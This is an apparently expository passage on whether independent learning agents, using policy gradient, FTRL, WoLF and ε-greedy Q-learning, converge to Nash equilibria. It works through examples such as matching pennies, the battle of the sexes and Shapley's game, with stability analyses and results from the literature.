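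Several earlier proofs were wrong on this point because they relied on a theorem that a noisy process cannot settle at an unstable point, since random fluctuations will push it away. At a pure profile, each agent plays only one action, so there are no fluctuations. Hopkins and Posch note that the proofs they examined reached essentially correct conclusions despite these faulty arguments. But Bournez and Cohen (2018) report in *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* that one published convergence theorem was false, because the rule it covered could stop at an unstable profile that was not an equilibrium.

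### Exploration that fades

Practical algorithms include random exploration or an entropy bonus, and either can hold a policy away from the edge. An entropy bonus of weight β changes the growth of the log-odds under natural policy gradient from Δ to

dL/dt = Δ − βL

An entropy bonus pulls the policy back towards an even split, and this pull grows with L, the log-odds of the better action. The policy settles at L = Δ/β, where Δ is the better action's lead in expected payoff and β is the weight on the bonus. For a lead of 0.1, the policy plays the better action 73% of the time with a weight of 0.1, 88% with 0.05, and 99.995% with 0.01. A small bonus therefore does little to keep the policy mixed unless the actions are almost equally good.

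Researchers usually reduce exploration during training, and often the entropy bonus too, because a single agent in a fixed environment eventually does best by exploiting what it has learned. As β goes to zero, Δ/β grows without limit and the policy becomes pure. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that habits from single-agent problems may have led researchers to use too little entropy regularisation in games with hidden information. A stronger bonus that keeps agents random may still not bring them to a mixed equilibrium.

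*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) shows the effect in a game much larger than the examples above. Big 2 is a card game in which four players, each with 13 hidden cards, race to empty their hands. The value-based agents began by choosing a random move half the time, steadily reduced that share to zero, and played greedily when tested. The PPO agents trained in self-play with one network in all four seats, so they were not strictly independent learners, but the pressures on the policy are the same.

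With no entropy bonus, the PPO policy's entropy fell steadily during training. By the end, the policy often gave one action a probability above 90%, even when there was no obvious best move, such as on the opening play. Patwa then trained two more agents with entropy bonuses and tested each agent against three kinds of rule-based opponent. In a four-player game, equally matched players would each win 25% of the time.

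| Entropy weight | Wins against random players | Wins against a simple heuristic | Wins against a stronger heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| 0.10 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

The moderate bonus did best against all three. Each figure comes from 1,000 games and has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the improvement from 0 to 0.05 is probably not due to chance in the test games. It could still be due to chance in training, because Patwa trained only one agent per setting.

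Patwa offers two explanations, that randomness makes an agent less predictable and that it improves exploration during training. The test results fit the second explanation better because the heuristic opponents follow fixed rules and cannot learn to exploit a predictable player. Against fixed opponents, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one. The bonus more likely helped the agent find better moves before it committed to them.

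### Deterministic policies without an equilibrium

The mechanisms that push a policy towards a single action act on each agent separately, and they don't ensure that the agents' actions form an equilibrium. Cauvin and colleagues prove that in every game, each player keeps returning close to some pure strategy, though not necessarily the same one each time. They also prove that if the players' strategies converge, the limit must be a pure Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium, so noisy learners there repeatedly become nearly deterministic but never converge.

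That second result is more reassuring than the findings of Börgers and Sarin or Posch because the players in Cauvin and colleagues' model receive a noisy payoff for every action at every moment, including actions they rarely play. An independent learner receives no payoff for an action it has stopped trying, so it can stay on a pure policy that is not a best response.

Low entropy is therefore poor evidence of equilibrium. Suppose two agents both end training choosing their first action 99% of the time. In the coordination game, they earn 9.8 out of 10, and neither could gain more than 0.1 by switching policies. In matching pennies, where the first action is heads, the same two policies have an exploitability of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1.

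## Which equilibria can independent learners settle on?

Sampling noise and exploration keep changing the learners' policies slightly, so they never stay exactly at an equilibrium for long. Learners can settle on an equilibrium only if learning corrects small deviations from it instead of enlarging them. With two players and two actions each, a short calculation shows whether learning corrects or enlarges them.

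Let p be the probability that Row plays its first action, and q the probability that Column plays its first. Row's expected payoff is a straight line in p, and the slope of that line depends only on q. At a mixed equilibrium (p*, q*), both players' slopes are zero. Gradient learners change their probabilities at a rate equal to the slope, so

dp/dt = a (q − q*)

dq/dt = b (p − p*)

To get a, add Row's payoffs in the two cells where both players choose their first action or both choose their second, then subtract its payoffs in the other two cells. Column's payoffs give b in the same way. The Jacobian matrix lists how each rate of change responds to each probability:

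| | Response to p | Response to q |
|---|---|---|
| **dp/dt** | 0 | a |
| **dq/dt** | b | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because a player's slope doesn't depend on its own probability. The eigenvalues of this matrix are √(ab) and −√(ab). A real eigenvalue is the rate at which a deviation in one direction grows, or shrinks if the eigenvalue is negative. A pair of imaginary eigenvalues makes a deviation rotate around the equilibrium at a constant size.

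| Game | a | b | Eigenvalues | Type of mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | 20 | 20 | 20 and −20 | saddle |
| Battle of the sexes (payoffs below) | 5 | 5 | 5 and −5 | saddle |
| Matching pennies | 4 | −4 | 4i and −4i | centre |

Learners approach a saddle along one direction and leave it along another, while they circle a centre. In both cases the eigenvalues add up to zero, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero. They can't both have negative real parts, so no mixed equilibrium of a two-by-two game attracts gradient learners from every direction.

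### Leaving a mixed equilibrium

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, a survey of learning algorithms that set prices and place bids, use a version of the battle of the sexes with these payoffs:

| | Column: opera | Column: football |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: opera** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: football** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If Row chooses opera with probability p and Column with probability q, Row's slope is 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2, and Column's is 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3. Both slopes are zero at p = 3/5 and q = 2/5, where each partner earns 1.2 on average. Bichler and colleagues swap these two probabilities, but at their values each partner would gain by changing strategy.

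Suppose the learners start at p = 0.61 and q = 0.41, use a step size of 0.05, and clip probabilities to the range from 0 to 1. Each step enlarges the deviation by 25%.

| Step | p | q | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.89 | 1.32 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

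Starting at p = 0.61 and q = 0.39 also puts both probabilities 0.01 away from the mixed equilibrium, but along the saddle's inward direction. The deviation shrinks by 25% per step, so the learners approach the equilibrium. If q starts at 0.3901 instead, they first approach the equilibrium, then turn away, and after 43 steps both always choose opera. With equal and sufficiently small step sizes, both learners end up always choosing opera if p + q starts above 1 and football if it starts below 1.

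Learners stay at the pure equilibria because the slopes there are not zero. When both partners always choose opera, Row's slope is 3 and Column's is 2. Both slopes are still positive after a small deviation, so both learners return to always choosing opera. The same is true at any strict equilibrium, where each player's best action is strictly better than every other action.

### Only strict equilibria attract

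For games with more players and actions, the main results concern learners that limit their regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, if the others had played as they did. If Row shows heads for 100 rounds of matching pennies and Column shows tails in 70 of them, Row finishes at −40. Showing tails throughout would have earned 40, so Row's regret is 80. A no-regret algorithm brings regret per round to zero in the long run, whatever the other players do.

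The best-known no-regret algorithms are the running-total rules that Cauvin and colleagues studied, called follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL). If y(a) is the running total, or score, of action a, the player uses the mixed strategy x that maximises

Σ y(a) x(a) − h(x)

where the regulariser h stops the player from putting all its weight on the leading action at once. If h is the negative of the entropy, the result is a softmax of the scores, and the algorithm is the same as natural policy gradient with exact rewards. A quadratic h gives a close relative of the clipped gradient steps above.

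If all players have no regret, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by committing to one fixed action. In some games, such an equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are each worse than some other action, whatever the opponent does.

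*No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proved that only strict Nash equilibria are both stable and attracting under FTRL. An equilibrium is stable if learners that start close enough stay close, and attracting if learners that start close enough converge to it. Earlier work had shown that every strict equilibrium has both properties, so the equilibria that are stable and attracting under FTRL are exactly the strict ones.

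Their proof for fully mixed equilibria, in which every player uses all its actions, follows a cloud of starting points through the space of scores. A player's score for an action grows at a rate equal to the action's current payoff, which depends on the other players' strategies but not on the player's own scores. This puts zeros on the diagonal again, so by Liouville's theorem learning can stretch or bend the cloud but can't change its volume. The cloud around a stable and attracting equilibrium would have to shrink to a point, so a fully mixed equilibrium can't be both stable and attracting.

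Pure equilibria avoid this problem because they correspond to infinite differences between scores, so strategies can converge to them while the cloud keeps its volume in scores. Suppose a player has two actions, and its log-odds for the better one start between 4 and 6, which puts the probability between 98.2% and 99.8%. Near a strict equilibrium, the better action's payoff advantage is almost the same for all these starts, so their log-odds rise at almost the same rate. When the log-odds lie between 9 and 11, the interval is as wide as before, but the probabilities range only from 99.988% to 99.998%.

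When some actions go unused in an equilibrium, Flokas and colleagues remove those actions. The equilibrium is fully mixed in the smaller game that remains, so they apply the first result there. They also consider learners that approach a set of strategies, such as a cycle, instead of a single point. For regularisers like entropy, every stable and attracting set contains at least one pure strategy profile.

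The theorem assumes that time is continuous and that players know exactly what each action would earn against the others' current strategies. It also assumes that players use all their best responses at equilibrium, which holds in almost all games.

### With only rewards to learn from

An independent learner sees only the reward for the action it took. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) prove that the same equivalence holds for learners with this little information, in discrete rounds instead of continuous time. Each learner updates its scores from sampled rewards, as natural policy gradient does.

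Because the feedback is random, a single unlucky estimate can throw learners far from any equilibrium, so stability can only hold with high probability. Giannou and colleagues show that, for any probability below 1, learners will stay near a strict equilibrium and converge to it with at least that probability if they start close enough and take small enough steps.

The learners must also explore, choosing a random action with a probability that shrinks over time. In a typical schedule, the exploration probability in round n shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/3), and the step size slightly faster than n^(−2/3). After 1,000 rounds, the learner explores about 10% of the time with a step size of about 0.01, up to constant factors. Exploration fades slowly enough that the learner keeps returning to every action. Without exploration, the learner can settle permanently on a poor action.

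The volume argument does not work for learners whose updates are random, so the proof that they can't settle on a mixed equilibrium relies on the noise in those updates. At the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, opera and football both give Row an average reward of 1.2. But in a single round, opera gives 3 or 0 and football gives 2 or 0. The update therefore moves Row's strategy even when Row is exactly at the equilibrium, and one round can take Row out of any neighbourhood smaller than that move. This shows that learners can't stay arbitrarily close to a mixed equilibrium, but not how far learners with very small steps will stray.

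### Stable does not mean reached

A pure equilibrium may not be strict, which is partly why the summary people often give of these theorems, "only pure outcomes are stable", is easy to misread. Bichler and colleagues consider two firms that each choose how much to produce. With continuous quantities, the game has one equilibrium, at 2/3 each, and gradient learners converge to it. If the firms can only choose multiples of 1/7, there are three pure equilibria: (4/7, 5/7), (5/7, 4/7) and (5/7, 5/7). None is strict, because a firm whose rival produces 5/7 earns the same from 4/7 as from 5/7. Such ties are rare in games with random payoffs, but here an ordinary discretisation creates them, so the guarantee for strict equilibria does not apply.

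The theorems also don't guarantee that learners end up somewhere stable. Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium, so no single strategy profile is both stable and attracting. Bournez and Cohen find the same limitation for a family of learners that see only their own costs. With small steps, these learners approximately follow the replicator equation, and if it converges to a stable point, that point is a Nash equilibrium. In general the equation may not converge, although the learners do approach equilibria in potential games.

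Nor will learners necessarily find a strict equilibrium if there is one. Bichler and colleagues prove this by adding a third action, "safe" in the table below, to matching pennies. One case of their game has these payoffs:

| | Column: safe | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: safe** | 1, 1 | −2, −1 | −2, −1 |
| **Row: heads** | −1, −2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, −2 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

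The only strict equilibrium is for both players to choose safe. But if both start by choosing each action a third of the time, safe earns Row (1 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1 on average, while heads and tails each earn −1/3, so Row plays safe less often, and so does Column for the same reason. As each player plays safe less often, it becomes a worse choice for the other. Once both play it less than a third of the time, it is the worst of the three actions, however they divide the rest of their play between heads and tails. Its probability goes to zero, and the players are left playing ordinary matching pennies, where they average zero instead of 1. The proof covers gradient learning in continuous time, and a positive share of random starting points leads to the same failure.

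A strict equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. Bichler and colleagues show that gradient learners with small enough steps reach the strict equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma from every starting point, although mutual cooperation would give both players a higher payoff.

Finally, the theorems concern the last iterate, so the average of the players' strategies may still approach a mixed equilibrium.

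### Other learning rules face limits too

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, show that a large class of learning rules cannot lead to Nash equilibrium in every game. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on its own payoff function and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. The class includes rules that don't raise the player's payoff.

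One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses at random with equal odds. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that player 3 is indifferent between its actions only when player 1 plays its first action 51% of the time, then player 1 does so in the only equilibrium and the others stay at 50%.

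A rule that always finds the equilibrium must keep player 1 still at that point. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule moves player 1 the same way from the same point in both. It must therefore also keep player 1 still at 51% in the original game, when player 1 should be returning to 50%. The same argument applies to 52%, and to the other two players. Near the original equilibrium, then, no player corrects its own deviation, and the Jacobian again has zeros on its diagonal. Its three eigenvalues therefore add up to zero, but for the kind of convergence Hart and Mas-Colell require, all three must have negative real parts.

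The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that react only to current strategies. Independent learners are uncoupled and have even less information, but they choose actions randomly and their value estimates may retain information about past play, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. It also doesn't prevent uncoupled rules from converging in restricted families of games. In two-player zero-sum games, for example, each player's payoffs determine the other's, and some uncoupled rules do converge.

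Randomness removes part of the obstacle. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies random rules for repeated games. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), no simple uncoupled rule, even a random one, makes play settle on a pure equilibrium with certainty in every generic game that has one. But a simple random rule analysed by Young makes play settle on a pure equilibrium with certainty in every weakly acyclic game, meaning a game where, from any combination of actions, some sequence of best responses by one player at a time leads to a pure equilibrium.

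Another impossibility result is not limited to uncoupled rules. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) gives a game in which no continuous dynamic, even one that uses every player's payoffs, converges to exactly the set of Nash equilibria. The result extends to approximate equilibria.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) explains why this theorem is a weaker obstacle than it seems. The game has three actions per player and depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no games have. The theorem also uses a demanding definition of convergence that treats all the equilibria in a connected group alike. In games without such ties, it is easy to describe a dynamic that converges, in which every player moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium.

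However, the players must know the equilibrium before they can follow this dynamic, and Biggar and colleagues show that computing even one step is as hard as computing the equilibrium. They conjecture that this difficulty is unavoidable, in the sense that if some dynamic converged in every game and each step were quick to compute, then finding a Nash equilibrium would also be computationally easy, even if the dynamic took exponentially many steps to converge. Nobody has proved this conjecture, and they argue that the usual techniques are unlikely to settle it.

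### Mixed equilibria that learners can reach

Most of the negative theorems require an equilibrium to attract learners. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) uses a weaker requirement, that learners near the equilibrium don't move away. Centres meet this requirement but saddles don't. The paper calls a mixed equilibrium uniformly stable if all the eigenvalues stay purely imaginary whichever payoff-improving direction each player takes. A player with two actions can only vary its speed, which changes the size of ab but not its sign. The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies is therefore uniformly stable, while that of the battle of the sexes is not.

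So and Ma prove that if an equilibrium and the strategies around it are uniformly stable, no nearby joint change would benefit everyone. This is a form of Pareto optimality, but with payoffs measured in a particular way. A player's gain from a joint change is what it earns afterwards, minus what it would have earned by keeping its equilibrium strategy while the others changed theirs. In a two-by-two game, the gains are

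Row: a (p − p*)(q − q*)

Column: b (p − p*)(q − q*)

If a and b have the same sign, both players gain from deviating together in the right direction, and the equilibrium is an unstable saddle. If the signs differ, any joint deviation that helps one player hurts the other, and the equilibrium is a centre.

Failing to converge to a mixed equilibrium can therefore be "a blessing in disguise", as So and Ma put it. In the battle of the sexes, the partners leave an equilibrium with payoffs of 1.2 each and reach one with payoffs of 3 and 2. Column's payoff temporarily dips to 1.15, because Row's move towards the opera hurts Column until Column follows. So and Ma leave open whether some uncoupled rule can escape a bad equilibrium while every player's payoff rises along the way.

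Pareto optimality in So and Ma's sense ignores any part of a player's payoff that the player can't influence. Suppose each player of matching pennies also receives a bonus of 10 whenever the other shows heads. The bonus doesn't depend on the player's own action, so it changes neither the learning nor the equilibrium, where each player now averages 5. If both always showed heads, Row would earn 11 and Column 9, but the equilibrium is still Pareto optimal in this sense.

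Learners at a centre don't move away, but they need an additional mechanism to converge, for which So and Ma use smoothed best responses. In each round, every player moves a fraction η of the way towards the strategy that maximises its payoff minus β times a regulariser. With entropy as the regulariser, this strategy is a softmax of the payoffs with temperature β.

When η is small, the eigenvalues of this process are those of a suitably scaled Jacobian, divided by β, minus 1. In matching pennies with β = 0.1, they are −1 + 10i and −1 − 10i, so the players spiral in towards the equilibrium. Near the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, the same β gives an eigenvalue of about +11, so the players still move away. Both results hold more generally, as So and Ma prove. For an equilibrium that is not uniformly stable, however, they show only that some regularisers fail, and conjecture that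 almost all do.

Convergence is slow because a smaller β brings the resting point closer to the true equilibrium but requires a smaller step size η. In matching pennies, the spiral turns outwards unless η is below about 0.02 for β = 0.1, or 0.0002 for β = 0.01. In general, the error after T rounds is of order T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

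The guarantee applies to players that start close enough to the resting point and know what each of their actions would earn against the others' current mixed strategies. An independent learner would have to estimate those payoffs from single rewards while the other players' strategies were changing.

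## What do policy-gradient learners do when the only equilibrium is mixed?

In matching pennies, two gradient learners circle the mixed equilibrium without settling on it. Let x be Row's probability of heads minus ½, and y the same for Column. Row's expected payoff is 4xy and Column's is −4xy, so with infinitely small steps

dx/dt = 4y

dy/dt = −4x

The squared distance from the equilibrium is x² + y². It changes at the rate 2x(4y) + 2y(−4x), which is zero, so the learners stay on a circle.

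Actual learners take steps of some finite size h. Each step sets x to x + 4hy and y to y − 4hx. When these new values are squared and added, the xy terms cancel, and the squared distance comes out 1 + 16h² times as large as before. The reason is geometric. A step follows the tangent to the circle, and a tangent leads outside it. With h = 0.01, a run that starts 0.1 away from the equilibrium goes like this:

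| Step | Row's probability of heads | Column's probability of heads | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | Row favours heads, so Column moves towards tails |
| 39 | 0.501 | 0.397 | Column favours tails, so Row moves towards tails |
| 79 | 0.393 | 0.502 | Row favours tails, so Column moves towards heads |
| 118 | 0.501 | 0.610 | Column favours heads, so Row moves towards heads |
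| 157 | 0.613 | 0.501 | the next lap begins, 13% further out |

After about 2,000 steps, or 13 laps around the equilibrium, the learners are 0.5 away from it and one of them is about to reach a pure strategy. Halving the step size postpones this to about 8,000 steps. Learners that estimate the gradient from sampled rewards move outwards faster, because random errors in the estimates increase the squared distance on average.

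If the players take turns updating, so that Column responds to Row's new probability instead of the old one, they still circle the equilibrium but no longer drift outward. The quantity x² + y² + 4hxy stays exactly constant, and at h = 0.01 the distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 2%.

### At the edge of the square

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the two players' strategies form a point in a square. The algorithm determines what happens when that point reaches an edge. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) analyses learners that clip their probabilities and take tiny steps. With these learners, a point that reaches an edge slides along it until the gradient points inwards again, and ends up on the largest orbit that fits inside the square.

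In matching pennies, that orbit is a circle of radius ½. Each player passes through a pure strategy twice per lap, while the other is at 50–50. For more than half of each lap, one player or the other plays a single action with probability at least 95%. Exploitability stays between 0.5 and 0.71.

A softmax policy has no such edge, because its scores can keep growing after its probabilities are almost 0 or 1. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) studied a simple learner that similarly keeps a running total of its gradient steps and clips the total only when choosing a strategy. If Row's total has reached 1.4, it has to fall by more than 0.4 before Row plays tails with any probability. Bailey and Piliouras prove that in two-by-two zero-sum games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium, at least one player uses a pure strategy in every round after some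 point, unless the players start exactly at the equilibrium.

For example, with h = 0.25 and both totals starting at 1, both players show heads for one round. Row then shows heads against Column's tails for two rounds, both show tails for three, Row shows tails against Column's heads for four, both show heads for five, and so on around the corners of the square. Between consecutive corners, one player is at 50–50 for a single round.

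After 100 of these stays, 5,150 rounds have passed, and in 5,050 of them both players used pure strategies. Anyone checking the policies at a random moment would almost certainly see two deterministic players, and late in the run they might see no change for 100 rounds. But exploitability in those rounds is 1, the maximum, and another switch will follow.

### Why the averages do better

Over those 5,150 rounds, Row's average probability of heads is 49% and Column's is 50%. These averages are close to the equilibrium, although the players' strategies in individual rounds almost never are.

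The players' regret determines how exploitable their average strategies are. Suppose Row averages a payoff of v over T rounds and has total regret R₁. Row's best fixed action would then have averaged v + R₁/T. Because payoffs are linear in Column's strategy, that action earns the same amount against Column's average strategy, and no other strategy earns Row more. By the same argument, if Column has total regret R₂, Row's average strategy earns at least v − R₂/T whatever Column does. These two payoffs differ by (R₁ + R₂)/T, and the exploitability of the average strategies is half of that. If both players have no regret in the long run, meaning that R₁/T and R₂/T go to zero, the exploitability also goes to zero.

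In the example, Row has lost 50 in total but would have broken even by always showing heads. Column has won 50 but would have won 100 by always showing heads. Each has a regret of 50, so the exploitability of the averages is ½ × 100/5,150, or about 0.01.

Standard guarantees of low regret require a step size that shrinks over time or is chosen in advance to suit the length of the run. Bailey and Piliouras show that any fixed step size is enough in these two-by-two games. Each cycle adds about the same amount of regret but takes longer than the last, so regret grows only as √T. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of actions. The proof requires both players to start from the same strategy and, contrary to the usual advice, to take sufficiently large steps.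 Large steps make the learner jump to whichever action has done best so far, much as fictitious play does, which makes its path regular enough to analyse.

Singh and colleagues proved a weaker result for two-by-two games that aren't zero-sum. With infinitely small steps, either the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, or they keep moving and each player's average payoff converges to its payoff at a Nash equilibrium. The second case arises when the mixed equilibrium is a centre, meaning that the policies orbit it. Each player's average payoff over a full orbit equals its payoff at the equilibrium. The theorem also holds for step sizes that shrink suitably, such as 1/k^(2/3) at step k. It assumes that each player knows the payoffs and can see the other's current probabilities.

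Payoffs can swing widely around their average. On the circle of radius ½ in matching pennies, for example, Row's expected payoff moves between −0.5 and 0.5, and the final strategies depend on where on the circle the run stops.

### Shapley's game

The regret argument doesn't hold when the game isn't zero-sum. In the battle of the sexes from the previous section, suppose the couple alternate between opera and football. Each averages 2.5 and has no regret, since Row would average only 1.5 by always choosing opera, as would Column by always choosing football. Their average strategies are 50–50, but this isn't an equilibrium, because Row should always choose opera against a 50–50 partner. The couple do well because they switch together, and their separate averages don't capture that coordination.

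Those two players followed a set schedule, but a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 shows the same failure in players who learn. Row wants to match Column's action, and Column wants to play one action ahead of Row, with action 1 coming after action 3.

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

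In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time and earn 1/3 on average. Under fictitious play, if both start with action 1, Column moves to 2, Row follows, Column moves to 3, and so on.

In matching pennies each stay was one round longer than the one before, so a single stay became a negligible part of the history. In Shapley's game each stay is eventually about 47% longer than the one before. The latest stay therefore always makes up about a third of all play, and in the long run each action's share of a player's history keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

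The players have almost no regret while they cycle. Apart from small losses when they switch, each earns as much as its best fixed action would have earned. They also earn more than at the equilibrium, because the cycle skips the cells where both players get zero. In the long run, each averages at least 0.4.

*On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria* studies the same game with multiplicative weights, which is another name for natural policy gradient with exact rewards. In various settings, these learners don't find the equilibrium either, even on average.

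### Recurrence and chaos

Learning rules other than plain gradient steps also circle in matching pennies. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that, in continuous time, this circling occurs under every follow-the-regularised-leader rule in every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

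The proof combines the volume argument that also rules out attracting mixed equilibria with a quantity that stays constant during learning. For softmax learners in matching pennies, this quantity amounts to the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q), where p and q are the two players' probabilities of playing heads. If Row starts at 90% heads and Column at 50%, the product stays at 0.0225. The players therefore can't reach the equilibrium, where the product is 0.0625, and neither player can reach a pure strategy, where it is zero.

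If every equilibrium leaves some action unused, the probability of that action goes to zero and the players keep cycling among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that these learners can converge in a zero-sum game only if its equilibrium is unique and pure. The learners' regret stays low throughout, so you can't tell from low regret whether their policies have settled.

In games with more than two actions per player, strategies can move chaotically instead of following a predictable cycle. With infinitely small steps, the players' strategies in a two-by-two game trace a path in a plane, where chaos is impossible. Rock-paper-scissors has two free probabilities per player, so the path has four dimensions to move in. According to *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer simulated the replicator equation in versions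 of rock-paper-scissors in 2002 and found chaotic paths in the zero-sum ones.

Cheung and Piliouras prove that with finite steps, multiplicative weights is chaotic in zero-sum games, including matching pennies. They do this by showing that the volume of a small cloud of starting scores grows exponentially. The plain gradient steps above illustrate why volume grows. Each step multiplies the area of any small cloud by 1 + 16h², so at h = 0.01 the area doubles about every 430 steps. For multiplicative weights with step size ε, a tiny difference between two runs takes at most on the order of 1/ε² steps to double. The effect remains when the step size shrinks slowly.

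This chaos is in the scores, which can grow without limit, so it limits how far ahead anyone could predict the players' preferences. In practice, two runs with nearly identical starting points can end in different corners.

### Learning fast when losing

Learners whose strategies circle the equilibrium need only a slight inward push to reach it. *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) provides this push by changing only the learning rate. Under its WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast") principle, a player takes small steps when winning and large steps when losing. A player counts as winning if its current strategy earns more against the opponent's current strategy than its equilibrium strategy would.

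In matching pennies the equilibrium strategy always earns zero, so Row is winning when its expected payoff, 4xy, is positive. Since Row's probability moves in the direction of y, Row is winning exactly when it is moving away from the equilibrium. The same holds for Column, so each player moves away from the equilibrium slowly and returns quickly.

Suppose the fast rate is twice the slow one, and Row starts 0.1 above one half with Column at one half. Column moves slowly towards tails while Row returns quickly. When Row reaches one half, Column has moved only 0.1 × √(1/2), or about 0.071. The players then exchange roles. Their distance from the equilibrium is 0.05 after half a lap and 0.025 after a full one, so they spiral inwards instead of circling. With finite steps of 0.01 and 0.005, the tangent effect pushes them outwards by about 9% a lap, which is far too little to cancel the inward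 movement.

Bowling and Veloso prove that two such learners converge to a Nash equilibrium in any two-by-two game. In *AWESOME*, Conitzer and Sandholm list the conditions for this guarantee: at most two players, at most two actions each, infinitely small steps, and an opponent whose mixed strategy is visible. The player must also already know an equilibrium to tell whether it is winning.

AWESOME, Conitzer and Sandholm's own algorithm, doesn't need the four conditions and converges in any finite repeated game when all the players use it. But it has to compute an equilibrium in advance. Each player best-responds when its opponents' strategies seem to have stopped changing, and otherwise returns to its precomputed strategy. The algorithm needs the game's payoffs and a record of everyone's actions, so it is not an independent learner.

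WoLF-PHC, Bowling and Veloso's practical version of WoLF, estimates the value of each action by Q-learning and shifts probability towards the action with the highest estimate. It classifies its current policy as winning when that policy has a higher estimated value than the average of its past policies, which it uses in place of the unknown equilibrium strategy. This substitution is reasonable in zero-sum games, where averages tend to approach the equilibrium, but no proof covers it.

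Tests in larger games suggest that the missing proof matters. In *Mutation-bias learning* (2026), Bauer, West and colleagues ran WoLF-PHC against itself in zero-sum games. It approached the equilibrium in matching pennies and in rock-paper-scissors with three and five actions, but with nine actions it got stuck near the edge of the strategy space. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that a different learning rate might have prevented this, but there is no theory for choosing one.

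Their own algorithm is a regularised version of Cross's rule in which the player also moves a small fraction of the way towards a fixed mixed strategy each round. They prove that in zero-sum games, with a weak enough pull towards that strategy and small enough steps, the learners keep returning to within any chosen distance of an equilibrium. The proof allows for rewards that come from sampled actions. The method worked with all nine actions but needed about 900,000 steps, and it was slower than the alternatives in matching pennies.

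Neither idea was enough with three players. In three-player matching pennies, the first player tries to copy the second, the second tries to copy the third, and the third tries to differ from the first. All the algorithms Bauer and colleagues tested ended up cycling. Two of the eigenvalues at this game's equilibrium have positive real parts, so, unlike at a centre, small deviations grow even with infinitely small steps, and a weak pull can't reverse that growth.

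## What do independent Q-learners converge to in small games?

A greedy Q-learner switches actions abruptly when one action's estimated value overtakes another's, whereas a gradient learner adjusts its probabilities gradually. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) analyzed the resulting dynamics in two-player, two-action games.

They study an idealised learner with no memory of earlier rounds. Its steps are infinitely small, so luck averages out and its estimates follow smooth paths. It is ε-greedy with a fixed exploration rate. Its estimates start at the highest value the payoffs allow, so it gives each action a proper trial before settling. If the learner cares only about the current round (γ = 0), the estimate for action a changes at the rate

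dQ(a)/dt = x(a) [ u(a) − Q(a) ]

where x(a) is the share of rounds in which the learner plays a, and u(a) is what a currently earns on average. One unit of time is 1/α rounds. With ε = 0.1, the learner updates its preferred action in 95% of rounds and the other in 5%, so an equal error in the preferred action's estimate shrinks 19 times as fast.

### Sliding between two actions

Suppose Row estimates the value of both actions at 3, but the first now earns 2 and the second earns 1. Whichever action Row plays, its estimate drops below the other one, and Row switches. With infinitely small steps, Row switches infinitely often and the two estimates fall together. When played, the second action's estimate falls twice as fast as the first's, so the two stay level only if Row plays the first action two thirds of the time, ignoring exploration. Row is therefore mixing, although it prefers a single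 action at almost every moment.

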